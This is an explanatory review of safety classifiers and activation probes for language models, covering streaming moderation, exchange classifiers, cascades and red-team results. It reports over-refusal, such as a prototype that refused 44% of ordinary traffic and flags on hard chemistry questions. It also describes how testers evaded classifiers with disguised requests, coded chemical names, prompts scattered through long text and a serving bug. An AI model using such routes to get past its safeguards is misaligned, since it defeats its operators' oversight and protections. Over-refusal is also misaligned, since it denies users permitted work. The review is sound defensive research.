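All the classifiers above are separate models that read the prompt as text. The guarded model also reads the prompt, and before it answers it may already have computed most of what a detector needs. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* by using a probe on the activations of Mistral-7B, an ordinary chat model. The probe had an F1 of 93.7 on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised requests, which was higher than three of the five separate classifiers they compared it with.

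*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) introduces another probe, HERALD. Language models process text through a stack of layers, often around 32 in models of this size, and each layer produces a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token. HERALD uses the vector of the prompt's last token because it can contain information from all the tokens before it.

The method has four steps.

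1. From labelled training prompts, it finds at each layer *l* the direction *v<sub>l</sub>* that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, allowing for the variation within each group.
2. For a new prompt with last-token vector *h<sub>l</sub>*, it measures how closely the two directions align: *p<sub>l</sub>* = (*h<sub>l</sub>* · *v<sub>l</sub>*) / (‖*h<sub>l</sub>*‖ ‖*v<sub>l</sub>*‖), a number between −1 and 1.
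3. It summarises the sequence *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, … in seven numbers, including the final value, the total rise, the share of steps that go up, and the layer at which the value first passes a cut-off.
4. A network with 288 parameters turns these seven numbers into a verdict.

For a harmful prompt, the sequence typically stays near zero for about eight layers and then climbs, while for a harmless one it stays flat or wobbles. On Llama-3.1-8B, 83% of the steps went up for jailbreaks and 49% for harmless prompts. Prompts with social stereotypes were much harder to distinguish, at 58%, and their signal appeared around layer 19, compared with layer 7 for jailbreaks.

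HERALD adds a few millionths of the computation needed to read the prompt. But the operator needs access to the guarded model's internals, and that model must read the prompt first, so HERALD saves only the computation needed to generate the answer.

HERALD's average F1 across eight benchmarks was 89.3 on OLMo2-7B, 86.3 on both Llama and Mistral, and 84.7 on Qwen3. The best separate classifier averaged 87.8, so HERALD beat it only on OLMo2-7B. On WildJailbreak, HERALD scored 98.4 with OLMo2, 1.5 points above any separate classifier, but that benchmark shares a source with its training data. On 412 prompts chosen to be unlike the training data, its score fell to 95.7, against 94.8 for the best separate classifier. HERALD did markedly worse than that classifier on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation.

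The comparison with separate classifiers may be unreliable. Mohammad and Bayazıt report an F1 of 96.4 for Llama Guard 3 on WildJailbreak, while Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured 67.8 for the same classifier and benchmark. Mohammad and Bayazıt may have mixed up the names of two classifiers, because their scores for another one, which they identify as an Aegis model, are all within two points of Chrabąszcz and colleagues' scores for Llama Guard 3.

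How much the shape of the sequence matters is also debatable, so the case for reading activations is stronger than the case for this particular method. The final layer's value alone gives an average F1 of 87.8 on OLMo2, and the other six numbers add 1.5 points. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probe ignores the shape and combines separate classifications from several layers. It was trained on the same dataset and had a higher average F1 on all four model families, including 90.2 on OLMo2, although the two teams may have calculated F1 differently.

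The false alarm rate on ordinary tasks averaged 1.1% to 1.4%, depending on the model. These tasks include school mathematics and programming, which are easy to distinguish from harmful requests. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the rate was between 2.9% and 6.1%.

Mohammad and Bayazıt also tested HERALD on Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, in which the model writes a reasoning trace before answering. Average F1 fell only from 84.7 to 83.4. However, HERALD took its measurements before the model had written any of the trace. The result shows that HERALD can still detect harmful prompts when used with a reasoning model, but the test did not measure whether it can detect harm that appears during the reasoning. Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge that if a prompt's harmful intent becomes clear only after extended reasoning, HERALD would not detect it before the trace begins. They add that every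 existing classifier that judges only the prompt has the same limit.

### What a prompt can and cannot settle

Input classifiers are most reliable when the user asks for something harmful in plain words. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that their performance varied more on disguised requests.

| Classifier | F1 on plain requests (SimpleSafetyTests) | F1 on disguised requests (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|
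| WildGuard | 99.5 | 97.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 96.8 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive setting | 98.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.5 | 67.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 91.3 | 59.9 |

Four of the five classifiers score about 98 or more on plain requests, while the scores on disguised ones range from 60 to 97. WildGuard's training data includes many jailbreak-style prompts and shares a source with this benchmark, so its high score shows that a classifier can recognise familiar kinds of disguise but is weaker evidence that it can recognise unfamiliar ones.

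Better pattern recognition may not help with dual-use questions. A parent and a poisoner can both ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. If they use the same words and the classifier sees nothing else, it must give both prompts the same score. HaloGuard's paired examples teach it to use a purpose that is evident in the text, but this question doesn't reveal one. Users can state a purpose, but the classifier cannot check whether it is true. HaloGuard's developers leave the final decision to the application, which can use the category and confidence score to block the prompt, ask for clarification or send it to a human reviewer.

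Sometimes only the response is harmful. Llama Guard gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and gets a reply that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe, so even an input classifier that made no errors would let this exchange through, along with the harmless prompts with harmful answers in Microsoft's data. A prompt may also become unsafe only in combination with earlier turns or a retrieved document.

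In other cases, whether an exchange is harmful depends on the response. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that writes a complex cost-cutting plan for a company and subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics. A request for a cost-cutting plan is ordinary, so someone has to read the plan to find the discrimination.

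Ball and colleagues also proved that, under a particular cryptographic assumption, there are language models for which no prompt filter can reliably tell prompts that lead to harmful output from innocent ones if the filter runs much faster than the model and can't access its internals. They built a model specially for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be contrived, so the theorem gives no error rate for filters around today's chatbots. It does mean that no fast external filter can be guaranteed to work for every model. The theorem doesn't cover activation probes, because they read the model's internals, but it also doesn't show that they would succeed where external filters fail.

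## Classifiers that read the output

An output classifier reads what the guarded model wrote, so it does not have to predict the answer from the prompt. Its main difficulty is timing, because chat services stream their answers and users see each token almost as soon as the model produces it. A classifier that waits for the complete answer has the most evidence, but by then the user has already read the text.

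*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice that operators face when a classifier checks the output. They can hold the answer back until the check finishes, which makes users wait, or show it sooner, which may expose users to harm. As a compromise, streaming classifiers score the answer again as each token arrives, and the service stops the answer at the first score above a threshold. The classifier therefore has to estimate from a prefix (the part written so far) whether the whole answer will be harmful.

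A classifier built for finished text is inefficient at checking a response as it is generated. If it rereads everything after each new chunk of 32 tokens, a 640-token answer requires 20 checks and 6,720 tokens of reading. As with HaloGuard's overlapping windows, more checks also mean more chances for a false alarm. *NExT-Guard* (2026) follows the usual rule for streaming classifiers and counts a response as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any point. Under this rule, even one false alarm per 10,000 harmless tokens could cut off up to 5% of harmless 500-token answers.

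### Training data from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic started from a constitution, as HaloGuard's developers later did. Anthropic's rules for chemical weapons restrict topics such as acquiring, producing and dispersing certain chemicals. A longer list covers allowed topics, such as school chemistry, common medicines and cooking. This list also includes harmful topics outside chemistry, such as forging an ID, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons information.

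Language models then turned the rules into training examples.

1. A "helpful-only" model, trained to assist without regard to harm, wrote requests covering every rule.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to each request. An ordinary chat model would have refused to write many of them.
3. Another model removed accidental refusals, which would have taught the classifier the wrong boundary.
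4. Automated steps translated and paraphrased the examples, varied the surrounding instructions and added known jailbreak styles.

The team also added ordinary harmless text collected from contractors. When they left out the examples based on the harmless rules, the classifiers became much worse at stopping attacks. Harmless examples mainly teach a classifier what to let through, but they also affect how much harm it catches, because the team chose thresholds that kept false alarms below a fixed limit. A classifier that mistakes text about cooking for text about weapons needs a higher threshold to stay below that limit, so it misses more real harm.

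### A score at every token

Anthropic's input classifier classifies text by predicting the next word, as Llama Guard does. The output classifier is also a fine-tuned language model, but a small added layer, called a value head, converts its activations at each token into a probability of harm. The system can save the activations for earlier tokens, so each new token requires little extra computation. Sharma and colleagues found the value head somewhat less accurate than next-word prediction in their tests, but chose it because it made streaming simpler.

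The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

*L* = λ · *L*<sub>NTP</sub> + Σ<sub>*t*</sub> BCE(*y*, *p<sub>t</sub>*)

*L*<sub>NTP</sub> measures how well the model still predicts the next token, and λ sets the weight of this term. Keeping this ability helps prevent overfitting. The sum compares the harm probability *p<sub>t</sub>* at each token with the label *y* of the complete response, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln *p<sub>t</sub>* for a harmful response and −ln(1 − *p<sub>t</sub>*) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake increases the loss the most.

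Two natural choices for *p<sub>t</sub>* are the value head's probability at that token and the cumulative maximum, which is the highest probability so far. The table applies both to an invented piece of safety advice, with one score per fragment to keep it short.

| Text so far ends with | Score at this point | Highest score so far |
|---|---|---|
| "Mixing bleach" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "with ammonia" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
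| "makes a toxic gas," | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| "so keep" | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| "the bottles" | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| "apart." | 0.08 | 0.62 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both rules stop the answer at "toxic gas", so the user never sees the advice to keep the bottles apart. In training, the summed cross-entropy for this harmless sentence is 1.73 under the per-token rule, because the low scores at the end add little to it. Under the cumulative maximum it is 4.03, because the mistake counts again at every later position. This larger penalty matches the effect in use, where one false alarm removes everything that follows.

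If the same six scores came from a harmful response, the cumulative maximum would reduce the loss from 11.40 to 7.21, because a fall in the score after the classifier has detected the harm would no longer increase the loss.

Training with the cumulative maximum from the start can be unstable, because at each position only the highest-scoring token so far receives a correction. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two rules:

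*p<sub>t</sub>* = (1 − ω) · (score at *t*) + ω · (highest score up to *t*)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. In the example, the score at "the bottles" would count as 0.15 at the start, 0.385 when ω is 0.5, and 0.62 at the end.

### Harmful answers with harmless openings

The loss also gives every prefix the label of the complete response, a problem that the cumulative maximum does not solve. Suppose that two answers in the training data begin "Here is what you need from the hardware shop", but one continues with a bookshelf and the other with a weapon. The classifier must give this opening the same score *p* both times, although one label is 0 and the other is 1. The combined loss on the opening is −ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.5. More generally, if a share *q* of the training answers with this opening are harmful, ordinary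 cross-entropy pushes the score towards *q*.

A score of 0.5 reflects the mix of training examples. On a real service, far fewer than half of the answers with that opening would describe weapons. A high score on an ordinary opening also makes a harmless answer more likely to cross the threshold if it later mentions something alarming.

Cunningham and colleagues addressed this in the later system's activation probe, which reads the guarded model's activations as it writes. (The activations also reflect the prompt, so the probe is an exchange classifier, but its training method addresses the same streaming problem.) They still label whole exchanges but give more weight to positions where the probe is confident of harm. If *z<sub>t</sub>* is the probe's logit (its score before conversion to a probability, with 0 corresponding to 0.5), the weight of position *t* is

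*w<sub>t</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>t</sub>*/τ) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> exp(*z<sub>s</sub>*/τ)

Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1. A smaller value would concentrate more of the weight on the highest scores.

Two positions per answer, the shared opening and the continuation, are enough to show the effect. Suppose the probe already classifies the continuations correctly, with a logit of 3 for the weapon (probability 0.95) and −3 for the bookshelf (0.05). The table adds up the losses for the two answers under two possible scores for the opening.

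| Probability of harm given to the opening | Ordinary loss, averaged over positions | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training gives 0.50 a lower loss than 0.05, while weighted training does the reverse. In the weapon answer, the opening receives only about 0.2% of the weight, so classifying it as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. The weighting also penalizes false alarms heavily. If a harmless answer has 99 positions with a logit of −3 and one with a logit of 3, that one receives about 80% of the weight.

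Before applying these weights, Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over 16 tokens, so that one odd token does not stop an answer. If 15 tokens have logits of −3 and one has a logit of 8, the average is about −2.3, a probability of 0.09. Without averaging, the odd token would have scored above 0.999. Averaging also delays detection slightly. If the logits switch from −3 to 3 when the harm begins, the average passes 0 only at the ninth harmful token. In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives older tokens progressively less weight, so that it has to store only one number. In the team's tests on recorded jailbreaks, the weighting and the averaging each helped, and using both worked best.

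### Marking where the harm begins

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard handles the opening of a response differently, by labelling the point where the response becomes harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a language model with one classification head for the prompt and another that scores each token of the response as safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" covers text that is acceptable under some policies but not others, and the operator can count it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The model has the prompt in its context when it scores the response, so it too is technically an exchange classifier.

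People find it hard to agree on the exact token where harm starts, so the Qwen Team automated the labelling. For each prefix of an unsafe response, several language models wrote continuations, and the full-response version of Qwen3Guard judged the completed responses. A prefix became a candidate if at least 85% of them were judged unsafe or controversial. This test alone would flag some harmless openings, because models may continue with harmful text whatever the latest token is. A larger model therefore judged the prefix alone, instructed not to predict what would follow. The first token flagged by both tests became the boundary, and every token from there on received the response's unsafe or controversial label.

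In use, the classifier flags a response only after two consecutive tokens score as unsafe or controversial. This removes isolated errors but delays the flag by one token.

Kavumba and colleagues think that waiting for explicit harm wastes warning time. When a reply is about to give the first step for building a bomb, the text so far contains nothing dangerous, but the next words probably will. Their classifier, StreamGuard, forecasts this risk. For each training prefix, they sampled 16 continuations, four from each of four models, scored the completed responses with Qwen3Guard, and used the average score as the target. If 12 continuations were clearly harmful and four clearly harmless, the target would be 0.75. An ordinary opening gets a low target if most of its sampled continuations are harmless, even if the response it came from later turned harmful.

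The forecast depends on which models write the continuations. Many openings look dangerous when those models readily help with harmful requests, but safe when they usually refuse. Forecasting may also stop an answer that was about to become a refusal, whereas a boundary detector acts only once the text contains evidence of harm.

### How accurate streaming is

The Qwen Team estimates that its streaming classifier scores about two F1 points lower than its classifier for complete responses. The gap is slightly larger for the 8-billion-parameter versions in strict mode. Kavumba and colleagues compare published scores on six benchmarks, while *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reports new tests on eight.

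| Classifier | Average F1, six benchmarks | Average F1, eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, complete response | 83.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, streaming | 80.4 | 83.0 |
| StreamGuard 8B | 81.9 | not tested |
| PGuard, best version | not tested | 86.0 |

PGuard adds a small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. Its best version carries forward a summary of earlier tokens. A version on the same model that judges each token's activations separately scored lower, at 79.5. Each token's activations already reflect the earlier text, so this gap suggests that explicitly accumulating evidence across tokens also helps.

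Streaming lowers scores by two or three points on average, but the effect varies widely between benchmarks. In the tests in *PGuard*, streaming Qwen3Guard scored 15 points lower than the complete-response version on S-Eval but six points higher on XSTest.

F1 also doesn't show whether the classifier stopped the answer in time. To test this, the Qwen Team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 harmful responses. The streaming classifier's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. Kavumba and colleagues tested the 8B version on the same responses and counted a flag as on time if it came before the end of the marked sentence. The classifier flagged 89.9% of the responses on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard missed 4.9%.

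In 91% of the responses, the marked sentence was the first one, so these results are little evidence of how well the classifiers detect harm that begins halfway through a long answer. A flag on the first word would also count as on time, so the results need to be read alongside a false-alarm rate. On harmless answers that share vocabulary with unsafe requests, that rate was 4.6% for Qwen3Guard and 4.5% for StreamGuard.

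*PGuard* reports that 86.3% of the harmful responses it detected were flagged within the first 10% of their tokens. This figure excludes the harmful responses PGuard missed and doesn't show where the harm began. PGuard has also processed the prompt by then, so some early flags may be due more to a harmful request than to anything in the response.

### When the stop comes too late

Sharma and colleagues checked how often harmful text gets out before their system stops an answer. They took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. When the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it at the token where the score crossed the threshold and asked a language model whether the text up to that point was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. A test that counts an answer as blocked whenever it is eventually flagged would miss these failures.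 Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe this way and acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

The 1.17% figure also depends on the service stopping at the flagged token. In Anthropic's bug bounty for invited testers, one report at first appeared to describe a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all ten test questions. The classifier had flagged the answers, but an error in the serving software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag. That is roughly a paragraph of English, enough for several steps of a procedure. Testing the classifier on saved answers could not have found this error, because such a test would not have run the serving software.

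### What the answer shows

Output classifiers are most useful when the harm is explicit in the answer, because they can catch it whether the prompt was plain, disguised or innocent. Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifier did better on attacks with unfamiliar disguises than on those with familiar ones. They suggest that a new disguise can change the prompt without making the answer unfamiliar. They also think that some disguises impaired the guarded model, making its answers odd and easier to detect. The classifier may therefore have done better on new attacks partly because those attacks worked poorly.

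False alarms during streaming happen for a similar reason to the errors on complete responses in Microsoft's data, where refusals and explanations contained alarming words. They are harder to avoid during streaming because the alarming words can arrive before the context that makes them harmless. In the bleach example, the warning comes after the chemistry. A refusal may name the weapon before offering an alternative, and a history lesson may describe an attack before explaining the consequences. A classifier that waits for context will make fewer of these mistakes, but users will see more of a harmful answer.

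Technical subjects are difficult for the same reason. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. At a fixed level of protection, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors, which suggests that the errors come partly from a limited understanding of chemistry. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public chatbot, the guarded model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. Across ordinary traffic, the classifiers added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, so they can noticeably burden chemists even when the overall increase is small.

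A broader policy produces more false alarms in everyday use. PGuard covers nine areas of risk, and its versions blocked 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless responses to ordinary text prompts. An operator could accept that rate if a flag only triggered a closer check, but probably not if it ended the conversation.

Some harmful answers can't be recognised without the prompt. If a user asks whether people of a certain nationality are less intelligent and the model replies "Yes, they are", a classifier that reads only the reply can't tell that it is harmful. Attackers can also produce such answers deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers persuaded a guarded model to refer to chemicals by harmless names, so that the answer seemed to be about food. Anthropic's 2025 system relied on its input classifier to catch attempts to set up such a code, but testers also found ways to scatter a request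 through a long prompt so that the input classifier missed it, which left each classifier with text that looked harmless by itself.

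## Judging the prompt and the response together

An operator who runs an output classifier as well as an input classifier can stop more harmful exchanges, but may also interrupt more harmless ones. How many more of each depends on how often the two classifiers make mistakes on the same exchanges.

### The arithmetic of two classifiers

Suppose an input classifier misses 20% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, while an output classifier misses 10% and wrongly flags 0.5%. The system blocks an exchange if either classifier flags it. If their errors are independent, the input classifier lets through 200 of 1,000 harmful exchanges, and the output classifier lets through 20 of those 200. Out of 10,000 harmless exchanges, the input classifier wrongly blocks 100, and the output classifier wrongly blocks about 50 of the other 9,900. Misses multiply, while false alarms nearly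 add:

*m* = *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> = 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%

*f* = *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> ≈ 1.5%

Adding the output classifier cuts misses to a tenth and raises false alarms by half, which many operators would accept. But in practice the classifiers' errors overlap, because some exchanges are hard for any classifier. In the next table, 200 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges are disguised. Each classifier has the same overall miss rate as before, and within each row their errors are still independent.

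| Harmful exchanges | Number | Input classifier misses | Output classifier misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 800 | 40 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 1 |
| Disguised | 200 | 160 (80%) | 80 (40%) | 64 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) | 65 (6.5%) |

The pair now misses 6.5%, more than three times the 2% that independence would give. In general, if ρ is the correlation between the two classifiers' misses,

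*m* = *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + ρ √(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>) *m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>)),

and in this example ρ is 0.375. An attacker would do better still than 6.5%. Someone who sends only disguised requests gets 32% of them through, and attackers naturally keep using whatever has worked.

Overlap has the opposite effect on false alarms. If the same chemistry questions trigger both classifiers, the second adds few new false alarms, and the combined rate could be as low as 1%.

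Developers can try to reduce how often both classifiers miss the same harmful exchange, as Anthropic did in 2025 by relying on the input classifier to catch coded exchanges. But both classifiers learned from synthetic data based on the same written rules, so they probably still missed some of the same exchanges.

### What each classifier added in 2025

In an ablation, Sharma and colleagues compared an early version of the system with and without some of its layers. They used a random 10% of the prompts from their bug bounty, which had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each response against a rubric, a list of key points that other models had drawn from an unrestricted model's answers. An attack counted as successful if the response scored at least half the unrestricted model's average.

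| Defence | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training, no classifiers | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first row is surprisingly low for a model with no defences. Sharma and colleagues think the testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards, so the answers no longer matched the rubric. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing defences than for estimating an attacker's chance of success.

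The input classifier let through about a seventh of the attacks that had worked against safety training alone, and adding the output classifier blocked three quarters of those. Sharma and colleagues don't report results for the output classifier alone, so their results don't show how much the two classifiers' errors overlapped. If the errors were independent, the output classifier alone would have reduced attack success from 14% to about 3.5%. A success rate lower than that would mean that the output classifier did worse on attacks that had passed the input classifier than on attacks in general.

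The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing 44% of requests at random would have cut attack success only from 14% to about 8%, so the classifiers were clearly recognising attacks, but they refused too much ordinary traffic to be deployed. An improved version refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and let fewer of these attacks succeed, though it had an advantage in the comparison because the testers had not designed their attacks against it.

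### One sentence after two questions

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. While the guarded model writes, the classifier rescores the prompt together with the response so far after each new batch of tokens. It saves its earlier computations, as the older output classifier did.

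In a response, the sentence "Mix the first two and wait an hour" is ordinary baking advice if the user asked how to make bread from flour, water and salt, but it could be an instruction for making a poison if the user listed three chemicals and asked what happens when they are combined. A safety officer might ask the same chemical question, though, and get a harmless answer about storage.

| Prompt | Response | Verdict the operator wants |
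|---|---|---|
| Bread question | "Mix the first two and wait an hour." | allow |
| Chemical question | "Store them apart, and leave the room if they spill." | allow |
| Chemical question | "Mix the first two and wait an hour." | block |

No pair of separate classifiers can classify all three exchanges correctly. The output classifier must pass the mixing sentence to allow the first exchange, and the input classifier must pass the chemical question to allow the second. The third exchange combines that question and that sentence, so both classifiers pass it. Changing the thresholds or using more accurate models would not help, because each classifier always gives the same text the same score. An exchange classifier can give the chemical question an intermediate score, then raise or lower it when the answer arrives.

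Testers exploited this weakness when they used coded answers and scattered requests to get past Anthropic's older system. Cunningham and colleagues expected the exchange classifier to help with both. A scattered request often becomes recognisable when the model starts to assemble it, and a coded answer is easier to read next to the prompt that defines the code. The researchers note that many disguised answers can be understood without the prompt, so an output classifier could in principle catch those too.

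Disguise also has a drawback for the attacker, because the guarded model has to work through it and answers less accurately. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly on the GPQA Diamond science test without disguise, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined scattering and disguise. Given the large gap between the two attacks, Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers could find methods that preserve even more of the model's ability.

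The exchange classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues gave their standard input classifier the response as well as the prompt. Any improvement over the older system would therefore have come from giving a capable classifier more of the conversation.

### How strong is the red-team evidence?

To compare the two designs, Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. This criterion makes sense if building a weapon takes many steps. As an illustration, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten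 steps is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. But a method that works on one question may well work on the next, and an attacker with such a method has a much higher chance of success.

Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries (18.7 per million) to the older design, which had separate input and output classifiers, and two in 226,000 queries (8.8 per million) to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 attacks got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail level, and testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did this for all eight questions, and finding it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run, mainly because the older system had used a smaller model to check outputs.

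Anthropic's summary of the work says that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts "by more than half". The rates support that description, but they come from only 15 vulnerabilities. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of all the queries. If the two designs were equally easy to break, it should have had about 24.5% of the vulnerabilities, or 3.7 of the 15. The chance of it having two or fewer would be

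*P*(*X* ≤ 2) = Σ<sub>*k*=0</sub><sup>2</sup> C(15, *k*) · 0.245<sup>*k*</sup> · 0.755<sup>15−*k*</sup> ≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25.

A gap this large in favour of the exchange classifier would arise by chance about one time in four. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because this calculation treats each query as a separate trial, although testers refine an attack over many queries.

The guarded models also differed, since the older design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the result much, because the 2025 experiments showed that the classifiers mattered far more than the guarded model's own training. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on an ablation with only one guarded model.

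Two later systems that judge the whole exchange, described below, also had fewer vulnerabilities per query than separate classifiers, with five in 569,000 queries and one in 198,000. Adding them to the exchange classifier's results gives eight in 993,000, against 13 in 695,000 for separate classifiers, and the same calculation then gives a probability of about 0.045. But the later systems used newer classifier models, and their testers had partly different questions and rewards, so joint judgement may not explain all of the improvement. The mixing sentence is good evidence that separate classifiers must sometimes fail, but these counts are weaker evidence of how often they do.

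### Making joint judgement cheap

Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because an alarm only leads to a second check that the user doesn't notice.

A cascade blocks an exchange only if both steps flag it, whereas classifiers in series block it if either one does. Suppose the first step of a cascade flags 98% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones, and the second flags 95% and 2%. If their errors are independent, the cascade blocks 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%, of harmful exchanges and 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, of harmless ones. The false-positive rates multiply, while the miss rates of 2% and 5% nearly add, to about 7%. Overlapping errors raise the cascade's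 false-positive rate, because the harmless exchanges that reach the second step already looked suspicious to the first.

If the first classifier uses *c*<sub>1</sub> units of compute per exchange, the second uses *c*<sub>2</sub>, and a share *e* of exchanges goes on to the second, the average compute per exchange is *c*<sub>1</sub> + *e c*<sub>2</sub>. In the first cascade, *c*<sub>1</sub> was about a third of *c*<sub>2</sub> and *e* was about 10%, so the average was about 0.43 *c*<sub>2</sub>, and the first classifier accounted for 77% of it. Reducing the second classifier's compute would have saved little, so the team looked for a first step that used much less.

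Cunningham and colleagues chose an activation probe. On a guarded model with 27 billion parameters, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. This makes *c*<sub>1</sub> almost zero. The new system also escalated only about 5.5% of traffic, so its average compute fell to about 0.055 *c*<sub>2</sub>. This is one-eighth of the first cascade's average, which matches the reduction they report.

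The probe's score also counts in the second step. For an escalated exchange, the final score is a weighted average of the two logits:

*z* = 0.55 · *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 · *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

If the probe is fairly confident of harm (a logit of 2) and the classifier is confident that there is none (a logit of −3), the final logit is −0.25, or a probability of 0.44. The classifier can thus outweigh a moderately high logit from the probe but not a very high one.

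Averaging the probe's score with an external classifier's helps because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the larger external classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, and it took less compute. The team chose the weights using the test data, which slightly inflates every pair's results, but equal weights worked almost as well. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

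The next table gives results for the four systems in the order the team built them. The vulnerability figures are high-risk attacks per million test queries.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
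| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A newer, more efficient classifier reduced the third system's compute use more than cascading did. The classifier alone cut it to a third, and cascading then nearly halved what remained. Some expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks against that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. No tester found one against the fourth system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

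The last figure in the table comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. Out of 100,000 queries, it would have escalated about 5,500 and refused 50. Anthropic's summary describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that were refused. Some of the 50 may have been harmful, so the figure is an upper limit on wrongful refusals and does not measure precision.

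Anthropic also presents the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%. Most of this drop probably didn't come from the new design, because in the table the team's own version of the older design, with separate classifiers, refused only 0.073% of queries. The final system refused about a third fewer queries than that version, but slightly more than the single exchange classifier.

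These refusal rates also reflect one policy at one time. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. According to the announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a flagged request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and the user is told. An operator can then tolerate more false alarms, because the user gets a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

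### Google's probes for Gemini

A cascade can judge the input without the response. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks inputs to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because a defender's request to test a system can look almost the same as an attacker's.

Google's cascade uses two thresholds. Prompts that the probe scores below the lower one pass, and the system flags those scored above the upper one. A language model judges only the prompts in between. Anthropic's system sends every high-scoring exchange to the second step, including those with the highest scores. Google's rule saves computation on prompts with very low or very high scores, but nothing corrects the probe's errors on them.

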